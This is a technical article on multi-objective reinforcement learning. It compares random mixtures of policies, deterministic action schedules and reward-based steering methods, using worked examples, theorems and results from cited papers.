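| Policy | Random draws in an episode |
|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin, then always stay or leave at once | one, before the first step |
| Leave with probability 1/11 at every visit to A | 11 on average, with no upper limit |
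| Stay six times, stay a seventh time with probability 0.59, then leave | one, at the seventh step |

The last policy works because six stays are worth 4.69 on the first objective and a seventh adds 0.53, so staying a seventh time with probability 0.59 adds the missing 0.31 in expectation. A single constraint requires at most one random draw, which doesn't have to happen at the start.

### Deadlines and other objectives

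So far, every objective has been a sum of rewards with the same discount factor. Main and Randour extend the results to a much wider range of objectives, including the probability of meeting a deadline and long-run averages. They require only that each objective has a finite expected value under every policy. Mixing at most d + 1 pure policies is then enough to match any achievable value vector exactly, and mixing at most d is enough to do at least as well on every objective.

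With these objectives, the base policies may need memory. In the paper's main example, a commuter chooses between a bicycle and a train that a strike is likely to delay. The commuter wants a high probability of reaching work within 40 units of time and a low average travel time. No pure policy gives a probability above 90% of arriving on time and an average below 27, but a mixture of "always try the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. The second policy requires counting attempts, so it is a fixed policy only if the state includes that count.

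Different discount factors can also make counting necessary. Main and Randour give an example with discount factors of 3/4 and 1/2, in which the agent decides how many rounds to wait before switching permanently from one reward to another. Switching immediately gives (5, 0), waiting one round gives (4, 1), waiting two gives (3.25, 1.5), and so on towards (1, 2). Each of these vectors is a corner of the achievable set, which therefore has infinitely many corners. The agent can reach each corner only by counting rounds, and randomising cannot replace the counting. A mixture of two such policies is still enough to reach any point on the upper surface.

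Randomness is also unnecessary if the objectives have a strict order of priority, so that the second objective matters only for breaking ties on the first. Main and Randour prove that, with finite expectations, for every random policy there is a pure policy that is at least as good in this ordering. They conclude that, in many cases, randomisation is useful only for balancing objectives against each other.

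Exact results are impossible in some problems with infinite expectations. Suppose an agent can repeat an action that earns 1 or move to a target and stop. The two objectives are the probability of reaching the target and the expected undiscounted total reward. A pure policy can repeat the action r times and then move to the target, which gives (1, r), or repeat the action forever, which gives (0, ∞). A random policy can get (1, ∞) by repeating the action once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, four times with probability 1/8, and so on, doubling the number and halving the probability each time. It reaches the target with probability 1, and its expected total reward is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite.

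No mixture of finitely many pure policies can match this. A mixture that includes the policy that never stops sometimes misses the target, and any other has a finite expected total. But finite mixtures can come as close as desired, because (1, r) is available for every r. Main and Randour prove that finite mixtures can always approximate in this way if every expectation is well defined, even if infinite. This condition excludes some undiscounted totals of positive and negative rewards, where the expectation might be infinity minus infinity.

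### Chance from the environment

An agent may not need to generate its own randomness if the environment is random enough. Suppose the state in the three-action problem also includes a random number x between 0 and 1, redrawn at every step. The agent can then take a₁ whenever x is below 0.5 and a₂ otherwise. This is a fixed policy, because the action depends only on the state, but its value vector is (15, 15).

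The environment has to provide suitable odds. If the state instead includes the weather, and each day is independently rainy with probability 0.3, taking a₁ on rainy days and a₂ on dry days yields (9, 21), which scores 9 under the minimum. No fixed policy that responds to the weather scores more than 10, which the agent can already get by always taking a₃.

This difficulty disappears if the environment is atomless, meaning that no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. A water level that varies continuously could satisfy this condition, but no environment with finitely many states can. Feinberg and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, atomless problems with discounted constraints have an optimal fixed policy. One of their examples is a machine whose wear is a number between 0 and 1. A controller inspects it every month and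 decides how much to repair.

For a single decision, we can again explain this by counting equations. Suppose a policy randomises between two actions throughout some range of states. If no single state has positive probability, we can divide the range into d + 1 parts that each have positive probability, then slightly raise or lower the probability of one action in each part. This gives d + 1 numbers to adjust, but keeping the value vector the same imposes only d equations, so some nonzero adjustment leaves it unchanged. The opposite adjustment also leaves it unchanged, and the original policy is halfway between the two resulting policies. Any policy that randomises is therefore an average of two others with the same value vector, so a policy that is not such an average does not randomise.

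Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, prove the corresponding result for occupancy measures in sequential problems. In an atomless problem, every policy, optimal or not, has the same value vector as some fixed policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved this in 2019 for a somewhat narrower class of state spaces.

If the environment is not atomless, "chattering" policies are enough. In each state, a chattering policy picks one of several fixed policies at random, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and takes the action that policy prescribes. Feinberg and colleagues prove that a problem with m constraints has an optimal chattering policy that uses m + 1 fixed policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that d + 1 fixed policies are enough to match any policy's value vector.

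To turn a mixture into a chattering policy, suppose the mixture draws fixed policy j with probability αⱼ, and that policy j makes νⱼ(s) discounted visits to state s. The chattering policy then follows policy j in state s with probability

αⱼνⱼ(s) / (α₁ν₁(s) + α₂ν₂(s) + …).

This is the share of visits to s that come from episodes in which the mixture drew policy j. For "leave at once" in the even mixture, it is (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), which is again 1/11.

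Sensors round their readings, so a controller never observes a continuous state, but a fine-grained reading can still give probabilities close to any desired value. Using the environment's randomness doesn't make the outcomes more predictable. In the example with the random number x, the rewards vary just as much between episodes as they would if the agent tossed a coin at every step.

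## Can a fixed schedule of actions replace the random choice?

An agent can blend a₁ and a₂ without randomness by switching between them on a fixed schedule. This is useful when chance is unwelcome, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin flip may be inappropriate. A schedule can come close to the value of a mixture, and sometimes match it exactly, but only if the agent gives enough weight to later steps and faces the same choice again.

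### White's theorem

White proved in 1982, in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, that a schedule can Pareto-dominate a fixed policy that no other fixed policy dominates. In the three-action problem, "always a₃" is such a policy. Suppose the agent alternates instead, taking a₁ at the first step, a₂ at the second, a₁ at the third and so on. The rewards for the first objective arrive with discounts 1, γ², γ⁴, …, and those for the second with discounts γ, γ³, γ⁵, …, so the value vector is

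(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.9, alternating a₁ and a₂, starting with a₁, yields (15.79, 14.21). The minimum is 14.21, compared with 10 for always choosing a₃ and 15 for the even mixture. The first objective gets more because a₁ comes first in every pair. Reversing every other pair, so that the agent repeats a₁, a₂, a₂, a₁, removes most of this advantage and yields (15.08, 14.92).

Always taking a₃ yields 1/(1 − γ) on each objective. Alternation beats this on the first objective at every discount factor, but on the second only if 3γ > 1 + γ, that is, γ > 0.5. Roijers and colleagues give this threshold, but it applies only to alternation. An agent that takes a₁ once and a₂ from then on gets (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)). This is at least as good as always taking a₃ on the first objective if γ ≤ 2/3 and on the second if γ ≥ 1/3, so this schedule dominates always taking a₃ for γ from 1/3 to 2/3.

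| γ | Always a₃ | Alternate | a₁ once, then a₂ | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1.33, 1.33) | (3.20, 0.80) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 0.4 | (1.67, 1.67) | (3.57, 1.43) | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 0.6 | (2.5, 2.5) | (4.69, 2.81) | (3, 4.5) | (3.75, 3.75) |
| 0.9 | (10, 10) | (15.79, 14.21) | (3, 27) | (15, 15) |

When γ is below 1/3, no schedule dominates always taking a₃. If the agent starts with a₁, it can get at most 3γ/(1 − γ) of the second objective, even if it takes a₂ at every later step. This is less than the 1/(1 − γ) it would get from always taking a₃. Starting with a₂ fails in the same way on the first objective. If the agent starts with a₃, it earns the same as always taking a₃ until it first takes another action, and the same argument applies from that point on.

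The even mixture has an expected return of 1.5/(1 − γ) on both objectives, so it dominates the policy of always choosing a₃ at every discount factor. This includes γ = 0, where only the first step counts, so later actions in a schedule cannot make up for the first.

### Matching a mixture exactly

To match a mixture that draws always a₁ with probability p, a schedule has to give a₁ a share p of the total discounted weight. Let xₜ be 1 if the agent takes a₁ at step t and 0 if it takes a₂, counting from t = 0. The schedule must satisfy

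(1 − γ)(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …) = p.

At γ = 1/2, this is the binary expansion of p. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025) use it in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* to construct a one-state problem that no fixed policy can solve. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, and its return is the number whose binary digits are its actions. The agent's goal is a return of exactly √2/2, so it must take the actions 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which never settle into a repeating pattern.

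For other discount factors, solving the equation means expanding a number in base 1/γ (10/9 when γ = 0.9) using only the digits 0 and 1. Boker and Henzinger (2025) explain in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* that such an expansion exists for every p between 0 and 1 if γ ≥ 1/2. A greedy algorithm finds it. At each step, the agent takes a₁ if the step's discounted worth is no more than the amount still to be assigned to a₁, and takes a₂ otherwise.

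For an even split at γ = 0.9, a₁ needs 5 of the 10 units of discounted weight. The algorithm starts like this:

| Step | Worth of the step | Amount a₁ still needs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | a₁ |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 | a₁ |
| 3 | 0.81 | 3.1 | a₁ |
| 4 | 0.729 | 2.29 | a₁ |
| 5 | 0.656 | 1.561 | a₁ |
| 6 | 0.590 | 0.905 | a₁ |
| 7–11 | 0.531 to 0.349 | 0.3144 | a₂ |
| 12 | 0.3138 | 0.3144 | a₁ |
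| 13–71 | 0.282 to 0.00063 | 0.00060 | a₂ |

The next a₁ comes at step 72. It barely changes the returns, because an agent that takes a₂ at every step after the twelfth already gets (14.998, 15.002).

The algorithm works as long as the discounted weight still to be assigned to a₁ never exceeds the total weight of the remaining steps. Taking a₁ at a step with weight γᵗ reduces both amounts by γᵗ. The agent takes a₂ only when the weight still to be assigned to a₁ is less than γᵗ, and the later steps have a total weight of γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ), which is at least γᵗ exactly when γ ≥ 1/2. The total weight of the remaining steps shrinks towards zero over time, so the weight still to be assigned to a₁ does too.

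At γ = 0.9, no repeating schedule gives an exactly even split. Measured in units of the current step, the need starts at 5. After each step, the agent subtracts 1 if it took a₁ and then multiplies by 10/9, so the greedy schedule gives 5, 40/9, 310/81, 2290/729 and so on. Whichever actions the agent takes, the numerator is never divisible by 3, so the fraction never simplifies and its denominator grows at every step. This means the need never returns to an earlier value, as it would have to if the actions repeated. A controller with a finite counter can therefore approximate an even split very closely but cannot achieve it exactly.

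Little is known in general about what these expansions look like. Boker and Henzinger quote the mathematician Nikita Sidorov on the expansion of 2/5 in base 3/2, which corresponds to γ = 2/3: "virtually nothing is known about this expansion".

### Gaps below one half

At γ = 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the total weight. An agent that starts with a₁ gives it a share of at least 0.6, and an agent that starts with a₂ gives a₁ at most 0.4, so no schedule of these two actions gives a₁ a share between 0.4 and 0.6. The second step creates two more gaps, from 0.16 to 0.24 and from 0.76 to 0.84, and each later step removes the middle fifth of every interval that remains. At γ = 1/3, each step removes the middle third, which leaves the Cantor set. For any γ below 1/2, 2ⁿ intervals of length γⁿ remain after n steps. Their total length, (2γ)ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows, so almost every share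 cannot be achieved by any schedule.

In the three-action problem at γ = 0.4, when utility is the minimum of the two objectives, the best schedule takes a₁ once and then a₂ forever, which scores 2. No schedule can score higher, because starting with a₁ leaves at most 2 for the second objective, and starting with a₂ leaves at most 2 for the first. Starting with a₃ limits the sum of the two objectives to 4, so the smaller is at most 2. The even mixture scores 2.5.

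Boker and Henzinger note that when the discount factor is below 1/2, at most one schedule gives any particular share. But it can be hard to tell whether such a schedule exists. They can decide this for discount factors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and they can also decide whether a schedule that eventually repeats gives the share. The general question for fractional discount factors below 1/2 was open when *Computer aided synthesis* (2017) discussed it, and still open in 2025.

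A higher discount factor doesn't always help a fixed schedule replace the random choice. In an example from Sorin's *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1986), one option pays (1, 0) and another pays (0, 1). At γ = 1/8, choosing the first option once and then the second forever gives the first a share of 7/8. At γ = 1/4, no schedule achieves this share. The first step contributes 3/4, which leaves 1/8. The second step would contribute 3/16, which is too much, and all later steps together contribute only 1/16.

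Short episodes without discounting have gaps for a simpler reason, which is that an agent cannot divide an odd number of steps equally between two actions. In a three-step version of the three-action problem, a schedule of only a₁ and a₂ gives at best (6, 3) or (3, 6). When utility is the minimum of the two returns, the best schedule takes each action once and earns (4, 4), while an even mixture of a₁ and a₂ earns (4.5, 4.5) on average. So a₃ can be useful in a schedule even though no mixture on the upper surface includes it.

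### Schedules with more than two actions

Game theorists solved the general version of this problem because they wanted to avoid relying on public random draws. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices in every round, and each player's discounted payoff corresponds to one objective. To achieve a weighted average of several outcomes, the players could draw one at random each round, but they would all have to observe the same draw. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that a suitable device for making such a draw may not exist, and that firms communicating to create one might break antitrust rules.

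Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, observed that deterministic cycles can do the same job when the discount factor is close to 1. A year later, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, published an algorithm that reaches the target exactly. With K actions, it works as follows:

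1. Give each action its target weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. At each step t, take the action with the largest remaining weight.
3. Subtract the weight of the step, (1 − γ)γᵗ, from that action, and repeat.

Before step t, the remaining weights add up to γᵗ, so the largest of them is at least γᵗ/K. If γ ≥ 1 − 1/K, this is at least the step's weight, (1 − γ)γᵗ, so no action ever receives more than its target. The sum of the remaining weights shrinks to zero, so every action ends up with exactly its target weight.

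The threshold is 1/2 for two actions, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. With d objectives, a target can be reached with at most d + 1 actions, so Dasgupta and Ghosh replace K in the formula with d + 1 whenever that is smaller. If the target is on the upper surface of the hull, Main and Randour's result shows that d actions are enough, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/d.

An example from Sorin shows why the threshold cannot be lower in general. Each of d options benefits a different objective, and the target is an equal share for all. If γ is below 1 − 1/d, the first step already gives one objective more than its share. Sorin proved in 1986 that every point in the hull is reachable when γ is at least 1 − 1/d. In that proof, each player may randomise independently in every round, whereas the 1991 algorithm uses no randomness.

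### The order of the actions

For an even split at γ = 0.9, the 1991 algorithm produces the schedule a₁, a₂, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₁, a₂, …, if it starts with a₁. The greedy algorithm starts with six a₁s in a row. Both schedules have the value vector (15, 15), but the value of the remaining episode differs greatly between them along the way. After 12 steps of the greedy schedule, the rest of the episode is worth about (0.01, 29.99), valued from that point.

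This is a serious problem in a repeated game, because a player with almost nothing left to gain has little reason to keep cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore also proved that if the discount factor is high enough, some schedule reaches the target while the value of the remaining steps always stays close to the target. They replace the single actions in their algorithm with short cycles, each worth roughly the target.

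Dasgupta and Ghosh have a simpler method. They choose a small region around the target and, at each step, take an action that keeps the value of the remaining steps inside the region. With two actions, this is always possible if

γ ≥ 1/(1 + w),

where w is the width of the region, measured as a share of the remaining weight. Allowing any share at all means w = 1, which gives the familiar threshold of 1/2. At γ = 0.9, w can be as small as 1/9, so a₁'s share of the remaining weight can stay between 4/9 and 5/9. In the three-action problem, the rest of the episode is then always worth between 13.3 and 16.7 on each objective. For an even split, always taking the action with the larger remaining weight achieves this.

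In one example, two players aim for average payoffs of (5.7, 4.125) by dividing their time between outcomes with payoffs of (5, 5) and (9, 0). They need a discount factor of at least 0.731, which is high enough to keep the remaining payoffs near the target and to deter cheating.

The order also matters if the discount factor is uncertain. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) builds on this method and proves that if the discounted average value of the remaining steps always stays within some bounds at one discount factor, it stays within the same bounds at every higher one. A schedule designed at γ = 0.9 to keep a₁'s share of the remaining discounted weight between 4/9 and 5/9 therefore also does so at γ = 0.99. The greedy schedule has no such guarantee. At γ = 0.99, its first 12 steps carry only 11% of the total weight, and the next 59 steps, all a₂, carry 40%.

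Schedules of this kind are also useful in games that end. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), the players follow the opening part of an infinite schedule. Each player pays deposits along the way and gets them back at the end only if nobody deviates. One application is a congestion game in which the players take turns.

### Objectives with different discount factors

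These results require the same discount factor for every objective. Dasgupta and Ghosh give a counterexample with unequal discount factors, and the same effect appears in the earlier problem, where the actions earn (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. The first fixed policy is worth (2, 0) and the second is worth (0, 10). A mixture that draws the first with probability 0.066 and the second otherwise has the value vector (0.132, 9.34).

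No schedule is as good as this mixture on both objectives. To get 9.34 of the second objective, the agent can give up at most 0.66 of it. Each of the first four steps is worth more than 0.66, so the agent has to take the second action in all of them. From the fifth step on, it can get at most 0.125 of the first objective, which is less than the mixture's 0.132. But schedules can reach points beyond any mixture of fixed policies, such as the (1, 9) found earlier, so neither method can replace the other when the discount factors are unequal.

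Schedules can then be useful even for a linear utility. Suppose the first objective counts double. The best fixed policy scores 10, and randomising at each step with constant odds cannot improve on it. Taking the first action twice and the second from then on scores 2 × 1.5 + 8.1 = 11.1. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that some deterministic schedule is optimal for sums of rewards with different discount factors, and that it becomes a fixed policy from some step onward. This holds when there are finitely many states and actions.

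### Long-run averages

With long-run average rewards, no single step affects the average, so the gaps disappear. Alternating between a₁ and a₂ gives an average of exactly (1.5, 1.5) per step. Repeating a₁, a₂, a₂ gives (1, 2), which maximises the second objective while keeping the first at 1 or more. To take a₁ in any share p of all steps, the agent takes it whenever its share so far is below p. Roijers and colleagues note that White's argument also holds for average rewards.

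Problems with several states are harder, because one action may keep the agent busy for longer than another. Suppose an agent at a depot chooses between a quick trip, which takes one step and earns (1, 0), and a slow trip, which takes three steps and earns (0, 1) per step. If it alternates between them, it collects (1, 3) every four steps, an average of (0.25, 0.75). To balance the objectives, it needs three quick trips for every slow one, which gives (3, 3) every six steps, an average of (0.5, 0.5). Choosing at random before each trip, with a probability of 3/4 for the quick one, gives the same average. The long-run average depends only on the proportion of quick and slow trips, and a fixed schedule can reproduce any proportion.

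Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, with one constraint on long-run averages, a "round-robin" policy, which rotates between options, performs as well as the best randomised policy. Ross conjectured that a steering policy, which responds to what has happened so far, would also be optimal.

Ross's assumptions exclude the stay-or-leave problem. In that problem, when returns are long-run averages and utility is their minimum, every schedule scores 0, as does every per-step policy, but the even mixture scores 0.5.

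### Decisions that do not come back

With discounting, a schedule does much better in the stay-or-leave problem, because the agent can choose when to leave. At γ = 0.9, leaving after seven stays gives (5.22, 4.78), so the best schedule scores 4.78, compared with 5 for the even mixture. The schedule cannot reach 5 because the agent cannot return to A to correct the remaining error of 0.22 in each return. At γ = 0.99, each step is a smaller share of the total return, and leaving after 69 stays gives (50.02, 49.98), which is almost as good as the mixture's (50, 50).

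In Space Traders, the trader chooses an outward route only once per mission, so the trader cannot divide a mission between teleportation and the indirect route. Any schedule is one of the nine fixed policies, so the trader must return to DI and loses the 3.3 units of time that mixing saves. The same problem arises in the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, where a single choice between left and right determines everything that follows and no later action can balance it.

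A trader who flies many missions can still rotate between policies from one mission to the next. Suppose four missions out of every five use TI and the fifth uses II. The expected number of successes in each block of five is 4 × 0.85 + 1 = 4.4, or 88%, and the average time is (4 × 8.5 + 22)/5 = 11.2 units. Drawing II at random with probability 0.2 gives the same averages, but rotation guarantees that every block contains exactly one II mission. With random draws, about 33% of blocks contain none.

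Rotation requires a counter that carries over from one mission to the next and a utility that applies to the average over several missions. Within any one mission, the trader follows either TI or II, so the expected return is that policy's value vector. Only the average over the whole block equals the mixture's value vector. A power plant with a yearly cap on emissions could use rotation, because the cap applies to the total over many days.

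A small number of missions limits the available proportions. With seven missions, using II once gives an expected success rate of only 87.1%, so the trader has to use it twice, which raises the success rate to 89.3% and the average time to 12.4 units. If later missions count for less than earlier ones, choosing a policy for each mission becomes another problem of discounted expansions, and the trader can match the mixture exactly if the discount factor from one mission to the next is at least 1/2.

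## What does an agent gain by switching according to the rewards it has received?

A trader who rotates between TI and II flies the same sequence of missions whether they succeed or fail, while a steering trader chooses each mission based on the results so far. Suppose the steering trader flies II, which always succeeds, whenever fewer than 88% of the missions so far have succeeded, and TI otherwise. An II mission always reduces a shortfall, and a TI mission starts only when there is none, so the shortfall never exceeds 0.88 successes. Since successes are whole numbers, at least 88 of the first 100 missions succeed. Under rotation, the number of successes averages 88 but has a standard deviation of about 3.2.

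Steering also corrects for a mistaken model. If teleportation fails 25% of the time instead of 15%, a rotation of four TI missions and one II mission succeeds only 80% of the time. The steering trader still reaches 88% by flying II in about 52% of missions. The disadvantage is that a lucky trader may fly some II missions that turn out to be unnecessary and finish with more than 88 successes.

### Steering towards a target set

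In 2001, Mannor and Shimkin, in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a learning method for problems with several objectives. The aim is to bring the long-run average reward into a target set, such as all vectors with at least 0.5 on both objectives. The agent needs a reference state to which it keeps returning. At each return, it does the following:

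1. Compute the average reward vector x so far.
2. If x is in the target set, follow any policy until the next return.
3. Otherwise, find the point C in the target set that is closest to x. The direction from x to C gives the weights for a single reward.
4. Follow the policy with the highest average of this weighted reward until the next return.

At the depot, a quick trip earns (1, 0) in one step and a slow trip earns (0, 3) in three steps. If the agent's average reward per step is (0.25, 0.75), the closest target point is (0.5, 0.75), so only the first objective counts and the agent makes a quick trip. The table shows the first eight trips, where the agent also makes a quick trip whenever the average is already in the target set.

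| Trip | Total reward | Steps so far | Average | Objective below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | second |
| slow | (1, 3) | 4 | (0.25, 0.75) | first |
| quick | (2, 3) | 5 | (0.40, 0.60) | first |
| quick | (3, 3) | 6 | (0.50, 0.50) | neither |
| quick | (4, 3) | 7 | (0.57, 0.43) | second |
| slow | (4, 6) | 10 | (0.40, 0.60) | first |
| quick | (5, 6) | 11 | (0.45, 0.55) | first |
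| quick | (6, 6) | 12 | (0.50, 0.50) | neither |

The agent makes three quick trips for every slow one, which is the right proportion. It only has to know which trip helps which objective, and it reaches this proportion without calculating it or knowing how long the trips take.

### Blackwell's condition

The method relies on a theorem about repeated games that David Blackwell published in 1956. Suppose the current average x is outside the target set, C is the closest target point to x, and a plane passes through C perpendicular to the line from x to C. Blackwell's condition requires that, for every such x, the agent has a policy whose expected average reward lies on the plane or on the side away from x. The policy doesn't have to reach the target set itself, and in the depot example neither trip does.

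We can see why this works in a problem with one state, where the agent can switch at every step. Let d be the distance from x to the target set after n steps, and let r be the next reward. The squared distance from the new average to C, multiplied by (n + 1)², is

n²d² + 2n(x − C)·(r − C) + |r − C|².

The condition makes the middle term zero or negative in expectation. If |r − C| never exceeds B, n² times the expected squared distance grows by at most B² per step. The expected squared distance after n steps is therefore at most B²/n. With B = 3, for example, the root-mean-square distance after 10,000 steps is at most 0.03.

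*A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) uses a version of the theorem for problems with several states, taken from earlier work by Shimkin and Shwartz. This version replaces single steps with cycles that start and end in the reference state. If the condition holds, the average reward converges to the target set with probability 1. For convex target sets, the condition is also necessary.

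If nothing opposes the agent, it can reach a convex target set exactly when the set contains a point in the convex hull of the fixed policies' average rewards. Switching according to the rewards it has received therefore gives the agent no average reward that it couldn't get by mixing those policies.

### An unpredictable environment

Blackwell's theorem also covers an opponent who may behave in any way, and against such an opponent, switching according to past rewards can achieve more than randomising with fixed probabilities. Suppose a cooler brings the temperature to between 10 and 14 degrees, a heater brings it to between 26 and 30, and the weather, as the opponent, determines the exact value. The target is a long-run average between 19 and 21. An agent that heats half the time may get any average from 18 to 22. Other probabilities shift this range but leave it four degrees wide, so none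 guarantees the target. An agent that heats when the average so far is below 20 and cools when it is above 20 reaches the target whatever the weather.

Mannor and Shimkin tested a version with both temperature and humidity in a simulated greenhouse. No policy that ignored past rewards could guarantee the target against every sequence of weather. They made the weather adversarial, so it pushed the average away from the target set. Steering with nine directions still kept the average mostly along the edge of the set in three runs of 100,000 steps.

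An average of 20 degrees is little use to plants that alternately freeze and overheat. Mannor and Shimkin suggest adding an objective that counts how often the temperature is outside a safe range, and requiring its average to approach zero. The agent can meet this requirement only if it can control the temperature closely enough, which the heater and cooler in the example do not allow. Even then, the requirement permits occasional failures, as long as the share of time they take up approaches zero.

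### What recurrence makes possible

Mannor and Shimkin assume that the agent returns to the reference state under every policy, and that the expected square of the return time is bounded. Under these assumptions, steering brings the average reward within a single long run to the target. Drawing one policy at random at the start doesn't do this. In the three-action problem, an agent that tosses a coin once averages (3, 0) in half of its runs and (0, 3) in the other half, and only the average over many runs is (1.5, 1.5).

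Alternating between the two actions, or tossing a coin at every step, has the same advantage over a single draw as steering does. Mannor and Shimkin acknowledge that, without an opponent, a stationary policy that may randomise at each step is always enough. In that case, steering's advantage is that it corrects for luck and for errors in the model.

The stay-or-leave problem violates the recurrence assumption, so steering does not help there. Every run still averages either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Discounting also limits steering. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the total weight, which leaves little time for good and bad luck to cancel out. Mannor and Shimkin left discounted rewards to future work.

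### Learning to steer

An agent that does not know the environment has to learn which policy is best in each direction, and with two or more objectives there are infinitely many directions. Mannor and Shimkin proved that a finite grid of directions is enough for the agent to come within any distance ε of the target set. Their main algorithm runs a separate single-objective learner for each direction in the grid. The number of learners grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵏ for k objectives, so halving ε with three objectives requires about eight times as many learners. A second algorithm uses one learner at a time and keeps the direction constant long enough for it to learn. A third chooses among a few ready-made policies.

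They also extended the method to maximise one objective while keeping others within limits. In a simulated queue with nine places, the agent chose at each step whether to serve the next message with probability 0.5 or 0.8, with a limit on the average probability. The reward was half the number of empty places. With limits of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the estimated best average rewards were 4.02, 3.92 and 3.45, which correspond to average queues of about 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1 messages.

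The reference state is a practical obstacle because an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which states it will return to. If it switches at the wrong moments, it may abandon a policy before it has had any effect. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) presents two algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering, that extend geometric steering to finding Pareto-optimal behaviour. Both performed substantially better than fixed policies. Q-steering significantly outperformed w-steering when the agent had no information about recurrent states.

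Q-steering can also be interactive, with the agent displaying the available trade-offs and a person adjusting the target point during learning. Vamplew and colleagues combined Q-steering with function approximation, which estimates values by formula instead of storing one for each state, to control a battery in a home with solar panels.

### Steering with continuous states

When states are continuous, such as exact temperatures, the agent may never return to exactly the same state. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) replaces the reference state with a set of states and requires a minimum number of steps between switches. It also uses a single learner that gradually adjusts as the direction changes. It proves a bound on the final distance from the target set that adds up the errors from four sources: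 imperfect learning, a limited class of policies, a delay in following the direction, and cycles that start and end in different states.

They tested the method on a simulated 50 m² room with a heat pump, under adversarial weather and occupancy. The three objectives were the average deviations from a comfortable temperature range and from a humidity range, and the energy cost. The table shows the results after 180 days, averaged over 12 runs. The distance counts only deviations beyond the limits and gives extra weight to humidity and cost.

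| Method | Distance from target | Temperature deviation (limit 0.5 K) | Humidity deviation (limit 0.03) | Cost per hour (limit €0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Mannor and Shimkin, 15 learners | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Constrained learning with multipliers | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
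| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

The new method came closest but still slightly exceeded two of the limits on average. Its lead over fixed equal weights is only about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. The older steering algorithm did worse than fixed weights, probably because its 15 learners shared the same 180 days of experience. Steering had a clearer advantage when the target changed on day 120. The new method moved towards the new target without retuning, although it levelled off before reaching it.

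### Multipliers as a record of the shortfall

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) arrive at a form of steering from constrained optimisation in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent moves between three regions. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of these it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Tossing a fair coin to choose each move solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

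The standard approach weights each constraint by a multiplier and adds it to the reward. Here the agent earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R₀ every second step. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it does best by staying in R₁ forever. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good, so the multipliers don't determine which one satisfies the constraints. As in the earlier tie among the base policies of an optimal mixture, the right weights determine which policies to combine but not how often to use each.

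Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts. They first train a policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs, so that it knows what to do for any weights. The agent then updates each multiplier after every block of steps:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η(cᵢ − average of reward i in the block)),

where cᵢ is the required average and η is a step size. If the agent spends too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the policy sends the agent there. As long as the multiplier never reaches the floor of zero, it is proportional to the total shortfall so far. The floor limits how much credit the agent can build up by exceeding a requirement.

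Adding up the updates shows why the constraints hold in the long run. After K blocks, the average shortfall is at most λᵢ/(ηK). If the step size η is 0.5 and the multiplier λᵢ is 1.5 after 1,000 blocks, the average shortfall is at most 0.003. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every constraint holds with probability 1 in a single infinite run if some policy exceeds every requirement and each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. The expected average of the main objective is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds how far any reward can be from its requirement. A smaller step size tightens this bound but makes the multipliers respond more slowly.

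In the three-region example, the policy kept jumping between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. Neither policy is a solution, but switching between them kept the agent in R₁ for exactly one third of the time on average. The agent therefore must keep updating the multipliers instead of settling on its latest policy. A standard method that learned the policy and the multipliers together showed the same jumps, but with a long delay. In one case, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 blocks, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000.

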